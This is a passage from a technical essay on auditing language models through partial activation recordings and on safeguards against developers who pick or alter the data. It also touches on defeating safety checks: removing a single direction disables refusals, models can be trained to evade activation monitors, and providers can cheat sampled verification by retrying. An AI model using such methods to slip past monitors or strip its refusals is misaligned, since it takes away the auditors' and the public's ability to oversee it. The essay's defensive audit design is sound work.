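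Recording one interior unit is enough to separate the two networks. It gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. These low trial counts depend on having just two candidates. The two networks also match in behaviour only at a delay of two steps, but He and colleagues showed that every recurrent network has a feedforward twin with matching behaviour at any chosen delay.

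They then left one unit of the parity network unrecorded. One step after the experimenter sets the starting state, the hidden unit's reliability has not yet affected the other three units, so the recordings are compatible with any reliability. In one case, they are compatible with values of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, where the maximum for four units is 1.21 bits. A valid 95% interval must include each end of that range at least 95% of the time, so it must include both at least 90% of the time. Its average width is therefore at least 0.9 × 1.13 ≈ 1.02 bits. That case is unusually bad because all the recorded units are equally reliable. In one example where their reliabilities differed, the minimum width was about 0.30 bits. More data of the same kind would not reduce the minimum width in either case.

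Reading the three units one step later solves this problem, because by then the hidden unit's errors have affected them. This isn't enough when two units are hidden, because the recorded units depend only on the parity of the hidden pair, and an error in either hidden unit flips that parity in the same way. He and colleagues define a unit's fidelity as twice its reliability minus one, so a unit that performs at chance has a fidelity of 0 and a perfect one has a fidelity of 1. They proved that the recordings depend only on the product of the two hidden fidelities, so fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80, whose product is 0.32, give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, whose product is also 0.32. This symmetry leaves about a third of φ undetermined, however long the recording is.

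Intervening on a single hidden unit removes the symmetry. If the experimenter forces one hidden unit to a known value, its errors no longer matter at the next step, and the experimenter can measure the other hidden unit's fidelity from the recorded units. Dividing the product of the two fidelities by this value gives the fidelity of the forced unit. The intervention makes the two cases differ by at most about two percentage points in the probability of any outcome, so telling them apart would still take many trials.

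The example audit has the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose a recorded unit and an unrecorded unit have the same activation on every prompt, but only one of them affects the answer. The auditor's data would be the same whichever unit it was, so D* is zero for the claim that the answer depends on the recorded unit. Recording activations on more prompts can't change that, but setting the recorded unit to a different value once would probably show which unit affects the answer.

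### Certified claims about language models

He and colleagues also tested claims about circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task. In one task, the model gets a prompt in which Anna and Tom went out and Tom gave the keys to someone, and it should continue with "Anna". They also ran a second prompt in which Anna gives the keys, so the right answer is "Tom". They then copied the outputs of a few attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, from the second run into the first. The copying succeeds if the model now gives "Tom" a higher probability than "Anna". The circuit size is the smallest number of heads for which copying succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

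Behaviour didn't determine circuit size. Six models with the GPT-2 small architecture were all 98.9% to 99.8% accurate, but OpenAI's original needed three heads and the other five needed two. The number of interventions needed to certify the size varied even more. In one of the two-head models, the best pair succeeded 96.3% of the time, and a certificate typically took 528 interventions. In OpenAI's model, the best set of three succeeded 90.5% of the time, barely above the threshold, and a certificate took about 94,000.

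Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. When the true rate missed the threshold by half a percentage point, the estimate still met it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The main audits covered seven newer language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, He and colleagues recorded the claim, the candidate heads and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted.

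In an audit of a safety mechanism, removing a single direction from the residual stream of five of the models cut their refusal rates for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Certifying that such a direction exists took 120 to 200 queries per model.

These numbers would be a misleading budget for the example audit. He and colleagues could read and change any head or direction, but the example auditor can't change anything. The numbers also leave out the search for candidates. The researchers used about 6.5 million interventions to find candidates and 1.5 million to estimate their success rates, compared with 340,000 to certify the circuit claims.

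Proving that no mechanism of some kind exists also takes more work than proving that one does. One successful set is enough to prove that some set of three heads works. To prove that no pair works, the researchers had to rule out every pair in the model, which took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. An auditor who wants to show that a model has no hidden mechanism of some kind likewise has to rule out every candidate. If the mechanism could be any direction in the residual stream, the auditor can't list all the candidates.

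Certification shows that three heads are enough to switch the answer on prompts of a certain kind. This helps predict the effect of an intervention but explains little about how the heads compute the answer.

### Coarse claims that survive missing units

Missing units do not undermine a claim if no possible activity in them both fits the recordings and makes the claim false. Some fairly broad claims about how a network works nearly meet this standard.

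In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues asked whether it is possible to tell which learning rule trained a network. They trained 1,056 image and speech networks with four rules. Two were versions of backpropagation, the standard method, which sends errors backwards through the network's own weights, and the other two sent errors back through separate weights. The researchers recorded summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of each layer's activations, at intervals during training. A classifier trained on these statistics hardly ever confused the rules, and it did nearly as well on new architectures.

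Nayebi and colleagues then left out units and added noise, using one architecture and only the two rules with separate backward weights. The activations needed far fewer units than the weights to remain informative. They concluded that recording several hundred units may be enough, preferably at widely spaced points in training.

This works partly because the classifier needs only averages over a layer and chooses from a short list known to contain the right answer. A random sample of 400 units gives the average activation to within about a twentieth of the standard deviation between units, however large the layer is. An auditor with activations from several training checkpoints might use the same approach to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The auditor would first need examples from models with known training histories. Nayebi and colleagues did not test language models.

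Researchers can also predict a network's output when many units are missing, but this is a weaker achievement. Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks From Many Partial Recordings*, predicted the output of small digit-recognition networks from about 20% of a layer's units almost as well as from the full layer. They count accurate prediction as a form of understanding. An auditor needs more than that, because a perfect prediction of the output would be consistent with both the parity network and the chain.

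Structural clues such as low dimensionality can also be weak evidence, since random networks share them. But an auditor of a transformer knows the order of the computation, which a neuroscientist usually doesn't. Within one pass, later layers can't affect earlier ones, which rules out some explanations without any extra work. The table shows this for an audit that includes layers 16 and 32.

| Claim about false statements | What the example audit can establish | What else it would take |
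|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 contains information about whether the statement is false | Yes, if the decoder passes its controls, because the recorded units are part of the layer | Nothing |
| The model works this out only after layer 16 | It can refute the claim by decoding the property at layer 16, but can't confirm it | All of layer 16 at every token, and even then a different kind of decoder might succeed |
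| The signal at layer 16 comes from layer 32 | It is false, because information doesn't flow backwards within a pass | Nothing |
| The model's answer depends on the signal at layer 32 | Nothing conclusive | Interventions |

### Adding a few interventions to the example audit

Suppose the developer now lets the auditor use 200 of the 2,000 runs for interventions. The auditor has decoded from layer 32 whether a statement is false, and wants to know whether the model uses that information when asked to judge the statement.

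One way to test whether the model relies on the signal is to replace the 820 recorded activations with those from a matching prompt whose statement has the opposite truth value. If the signal is spread evenly over the layer, this changes only about a tenth of it. The verdict may then stay the same even if the model relies on the signal, because the other 7,372 units still carry the original. Making the change ten times as large would compensate in principle, but it would push the recorded units far outside their normal range and could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

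An auditor would do better to intervene on the whole layer, using software that runs on the developer's machines. The auditor submits a list of true statements and a list of false ones. The software calculates the difference between the average activations for the two lists, removes that direction from the activations while the model judges new statements, and returns only the verdicts. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses the same difference in averages to build its candidate directions for refusal.

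The auditor might claim that removing this direction changes the verdict on more than 90% of false statements that the model would otherwise call false. If the true rate were 90% or less, the probability of 29 changes in a row would be at most 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%. So 29 successes out of 29 would establish the claim at the 5% level, if the auditor chose the direction and the number of trials beforehand and drew the statements at random. For a threshold of 50%, five out of five would be enough. With so few runs, the auditor should set the threshold well below the success rate they expect.

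They should also remove random directions in some runs. If that changes the verdict just as often, the cause may simply be that the model was disturbed. The Gemma experiment used random features as this control and also checked that the model's text stayed coherent.

A null result is harder to interpret, as neuroscientists have found with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain whose neurons track decisions as they form. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing LIP on one side of the brain biased monkeys' choices in some studies but had no effect in another. The brain can compensate for the silencing, according to *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, so researchers who test at the wrong time may miss a real effect.

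When an auditor removes part of a model's computation, other components can compensate within the same run, even though the weights don't change. GPT-2 small has "backup name mover" heads, which take over when the heads that usually supply the name are switched off. If removing the direction at layer 32 has no effect, the auditor could use the remaining runs to remove the corresponding directions at several layers at once.

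## Guarding against selective or altered activation data

So far the example auditor has received the activations of a random tenth of the units in each readable layer and assumed they were accurate. A developer that could be harmed by the audit's findings might choose the units itself, or change the numbers before handing them over.

### When the developer picks the units

Suppose a feature sits on 44 of a layer's 8,192 units. An auditor who sees a random tenth of the layer, about 820 units, has only about a 1% chance of missing the feature. But if the developer picks the 820 units, it can take them all from the other 8,148, and the auditor is certain to miss the feature.

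A developer that chooses which units to release can mostly hide a feature even if it is spread over the whole layer. Suppose the feature's strength varies from unit to unit like draws from a normal distribution, and a decoder on the full layer would reach a d′ of 6. A decoder on 820 random units would then be 83% accurate. The 820 units with the weakest signal hold only about 0.05% of the full layer's d′², so a decoder on those units would have a d′ of 0.14 and be 53% accurate, even though every released value was genuine. Projections are no safer if the developer chooses the weights, because it can set all 820 weight vectors at right angles to the feature.

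A developer can have innocent reasons for choosing which units to release. It may release a particular layer because its monitoring software already records that layer, or withhold units that it thinks reveal trade secrets. Such choices can still bias the results, even if the developer didn't make them to influence the audit. The auditor can ask for the selection rule and apply it to an open model to see how much it changes the results.

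A developer that has already run its own decoders can use the results to choose which units to share. It can draw random subsets until one looks harmless, rather than pick units by hand. For the feature on 44 units, this would take about 100 draws on average, and the auditor couldn't tell whether it had received the first draw or the hundredth.

The subset of activations should not be chosen until training ends, because developers can train models to evade activation monitors.

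### Five safeguards, in order

The auditor starts by writing down the property, the labels, the layers, the decoder and the result that would count as a finding. This stops either side from changing the test after seeing the data. It also protects the developer from false alarms, since an auditor who ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one. A surprising pattern that turns up later is then only a lead for the next audit. Because the developer could use the plan to decide what to hide, the auditor can publish a hash of it instead. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. Adding a random number to the file before hashing it stops anyone from confirming a guess about its contents.

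Next, the developer commits to a model version by publishing a hash of the weights, much as a provider does in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026). This guards against fairwashing, in which a provider swaps in a better-behaved model during an audit (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*). A hash of the weights is not enough, because a developer can also change a model's behaviour while it runs. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a commitment that also covers the serving code, the sampling settings, any rules for steering activations or filtering outputs, and the time. For an audit of activations, the commitment should also include the chat template and the number format.

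The hashes are easy to compute, but the developer has to keep the old version running after newer ones replace it. Charnock and colleagues note that this stable access also makes it harder for developers to disclose only their best runs. A hash can't show that customers get the same model, so the auditor should send some prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the outputs.

The two sides draw the units or the projection weights only after that. The auditor picks a random number and sends its hash, the developer replies with a random number of its own, and the auditor reveals the first number. The sum of the two numbers determines the draw. If either side chose its number at random, the other can't steer the result. The exchange takes almost no computation. The two sides should use the same draw for all prompts, so that the auditor can't rebuild the whole layer from repeated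 runs, and make a new draw for each new model version.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows how a provider can cheat an audit if it controls which parts of a computation are sampled. In the paper's system, the provider splits a model's computation into pieces, commits to the activations at every boundary between pieces, and then proves that a random sample of the pieces is correct. If the sample depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can fake the activations at a boundary, see which pieces would be sampled, and retry until the sample misses the fake. In a test on GPT-2, a sample of ten pieces should have caught the fake 65% of the time, but a provider that could retry evaded detection after three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. Registering many commitments and picking one after the draw would work just as well, so the auditor should accept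 only one. The auditor should also record any refusal to deliver data after a draw that is unfavourable to the provider.

The auditor keeps the prompts secret until the developer has committed to the model, so that the developer can't train on them. Guo and colleagues go further by having the auditor pose as an ordinary customer and ask for evidence only after the answers have arrived. For an audit of activations, the developer would have to save the 3,280 readings for every request that might later be audited, at about 6.6 kilobytes per request. Each set of prompts can be kept secret for only one audit, because the developer sees the prompts when it runs them. Writing and labelling 2,000 new prompts for each audit may well cost more than all the other safeguards together.

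Finally, the auditor asks for spot checks of units outside the draw. These work best if the developer has committed to every activation before it knows which ones it will have to show, which it can do with a Merkle tree, a standard structure in cryptography. The developer hashes each unit's 2,000 readings, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, which takes 19 rounds for the model's 524,288 units. It sends this final hash to the auditor before the draw. The developer later sends 19 other hashes with each unit it reveals, so the auditor can recompute the final hash and confirm that the readings haven't changed. This adds about 2 megabytes to the 13 megabytes of activations, and the developer has to store about 2.1 gigabytes.

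If the developer had altered 2% of the units, 200 random spot checks would include at least one of them 98% of the time. But the auditor still has to recognise an altered unit, because the commitment proves only that the readings haven't changed since the developer committed to them. Spot checks also reveal more of the model, so the developer and auditor should agree beforehand on a maximum number of checks.

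### Checking readings against the model's behaviour

The last layer is the easiest to check, because a fixed matrix turns its activations into the scores that determine the output probabilities. An auditor with that matrix and the activations of all 8,192 units could recompute the probabilities and compare them with the ones a customer gets.

The example auditor has neither and needs a weaker test. If the developer also returns 8,193 log-probabilities per prompt, the value of each last-layer unit (after the final rescaling) should equal a weighted sum of the differences between them, with the same weights on every prompt. An exact test would take more than 8,192 prompts, because with only 2,000 the 8,192 weights could fit even made-up readings. A regularised fit, tested on held-out prompts, could expose random numbers with fewer prompts but would probably miss subtle changes. Neither test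 covers the other three layers.

The auditor can check the readings from every layer by slipping some prompts in twice, ideally on different days, and comparing the results. This catches numbers that the developer makes up separately for each run, as well as an unannounced change of model. It doesn't catch a developer that alters the readings in the same way each time.

### How much honest readings differ

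To use repeated runs, the auditor has to know how much two unaltered readings can differ. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by varying the number format and the batch size (how many requests the model processes together) and checking whether 768 decoders still gave the same verdicts.

The number format had the largest effect on how much the activations varied. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size typically moved the activations at the last prompt token by 0.5% to 1.3% of the vector's length. In float16, which keeps three more binary digits of precision, the change was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit format, two of the models gave identical activations for at least 99.9% of prompts, and the third model's activations differed by less than a millionth.

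The decoders' results barely changed. At the last prompt token, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points, and 0.076% of individual verdicts changed, which would be one or two of the example audit's 2,000 prompts. By the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the replies themselves had diverged. The rate was 0.15% where the generated tokens matched and 12.9% where they differed. Most of these changes didn't show up in accuracy because verdicts changed about equally often in both directions. An auditor who compares two runs should therefore count changed verdicts.

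A 1% difference between runs is normal for bfloat16 readings at the last prompt token, but a 10% difference needs an explanation. A developer could still hide a deliberate change within the tolerance. If rounding noise of 1% is spread evenly over 820 units, it moves the activations by only about 0.035% along the direction a decoder reads. A deliberate change of the same size along that direction moves them by the full 1%, about 29 times as far. Khatri found no systematic direction in the rounding noise, so it should largely cancel when the auditor averages the change in decoder scores over many repeated prompts, while a deliberate shift that appears in only one of the two runs would remain.

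These tolerances may not hold for large commercial models. Khatri tested batches of at most 16 requests and two fairly easy tasks, detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The auditor could ask for 32-bit runs to get a much tighter tolerance, but they need twice the memory of 16-bit runs, and the developer may not serve the model that way. *LLM-42* (2026) describes an alternative, serving software that makes only selected requests reproducible, such as those for audits. But if a request is marked for this treatment, the developer could infer that it comes from an auditor.

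### Activation fingerprints

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can check the provider's activations by recomputing them. Fingerprints reduce how much data the provider has to store and send for this check. Once every 32 tokens, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations of the last layer, chosen because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It encodes these in 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of a model with 8 billion parameters. The verifier feeds the finished text through the trusted copy in one pass, which is much faster than generating the text.

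The verifier rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much. Across different graphics processors and software, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67. The method also detected every substituted model and every run in lower precision than the verifier expected. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect.

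Karvonen and colleagues replaced the largest values with random projections, which needed 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. They also found that ordinary software differences can look like tampering. For one model, switching to another widely used program changed the outputs about as much as a lower-precision setting that the test was meant to catch. They suggest choosing one reference set-up and deciding in advance how large a deviation is acceptable. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation and narrows any dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to recheck.

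Fingerprints can't prove that a model generated a given text, because a provider could produce the text some other way and then compute matching activations. That matters little in the example audit, where the auditor writes the prompts and needs only the activations from those prompts. The bigger obstacle is that an outside auditor has no copy of a closed model.

An evaluator working at the developer's offices might be able to check the activation data by rerunning prompts on the committed weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluations but considered them unfeasible at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work on site. If the developer had altered the data for 10% of the 2,000 prompts, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the affected prompts.

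### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can let an auditor verify a result without seeing the model's weights. The chip signs a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, and anyone can check the signature. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer sends an encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and prompts. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result that includes hashes of the model, the code and the prompts. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the prompts hidden from the developer. The same set-up could run an auditor's decoder on all the units and show that the result is genuine.

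Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. GPUs with enclave support are much cheaper to use. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% to 30% longer. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. Even a 40% loss would hardly matter for 2,000 prompts, but it would matter if the developer had to serve every customer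 from an enclave.

The more serious weakness is physical. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign an enclave's statements. An attacker with those keys can run AI software outside the enclave while appearing to run it inside. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it owns the hardware, so an audit enclave should run on a machine in someone else's custody. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers so that readers can choose which one to trust, but then a flaw in any of the chips could expose the weights or the prompts.

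### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trusting a chip. But these proofs take a long time to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the example audit's 2,000 passes would take about 19 days, and the audited model is four times as large.

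Faster methods check only part of the computation. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all the activations, then follow random paths back from the output to the input. At each unit, they check that the activation follows from the weights and the activations feeding into it. This takes milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's internal values. The security argument covers only the substitution of a noticeably different model, though the method withstood the other attacks they tried. Checking single units at random worked less well because differences between models tended to show up only in late layers, so checks in early layers could miss a substituted model.

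Lim and Yong applied their method to a model with 70 billion parameters. Proving five of its 163 pieces took 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the proofs in 46 seconds without the weights. Three of the five were chosen at random from 161 pieces, so a single faulty piece among those 161 would go undetected 98% of the time. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which took 13.5 hours to run on a very short text. On a much smaller model, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original only 85% of the time, so its activations may differ from those of the model customers use. Lim and Yong don't claim that the method is zero-knowledge. They work for a company that plans to sell services based on it.

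Guo and colleagues limit the loss of throughput to about 1% by proving only a small random share of requests. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and does so to save money. A developer under audit might instead use extra computing power to hide something, and cheat only on the few prompts that would reveal it.
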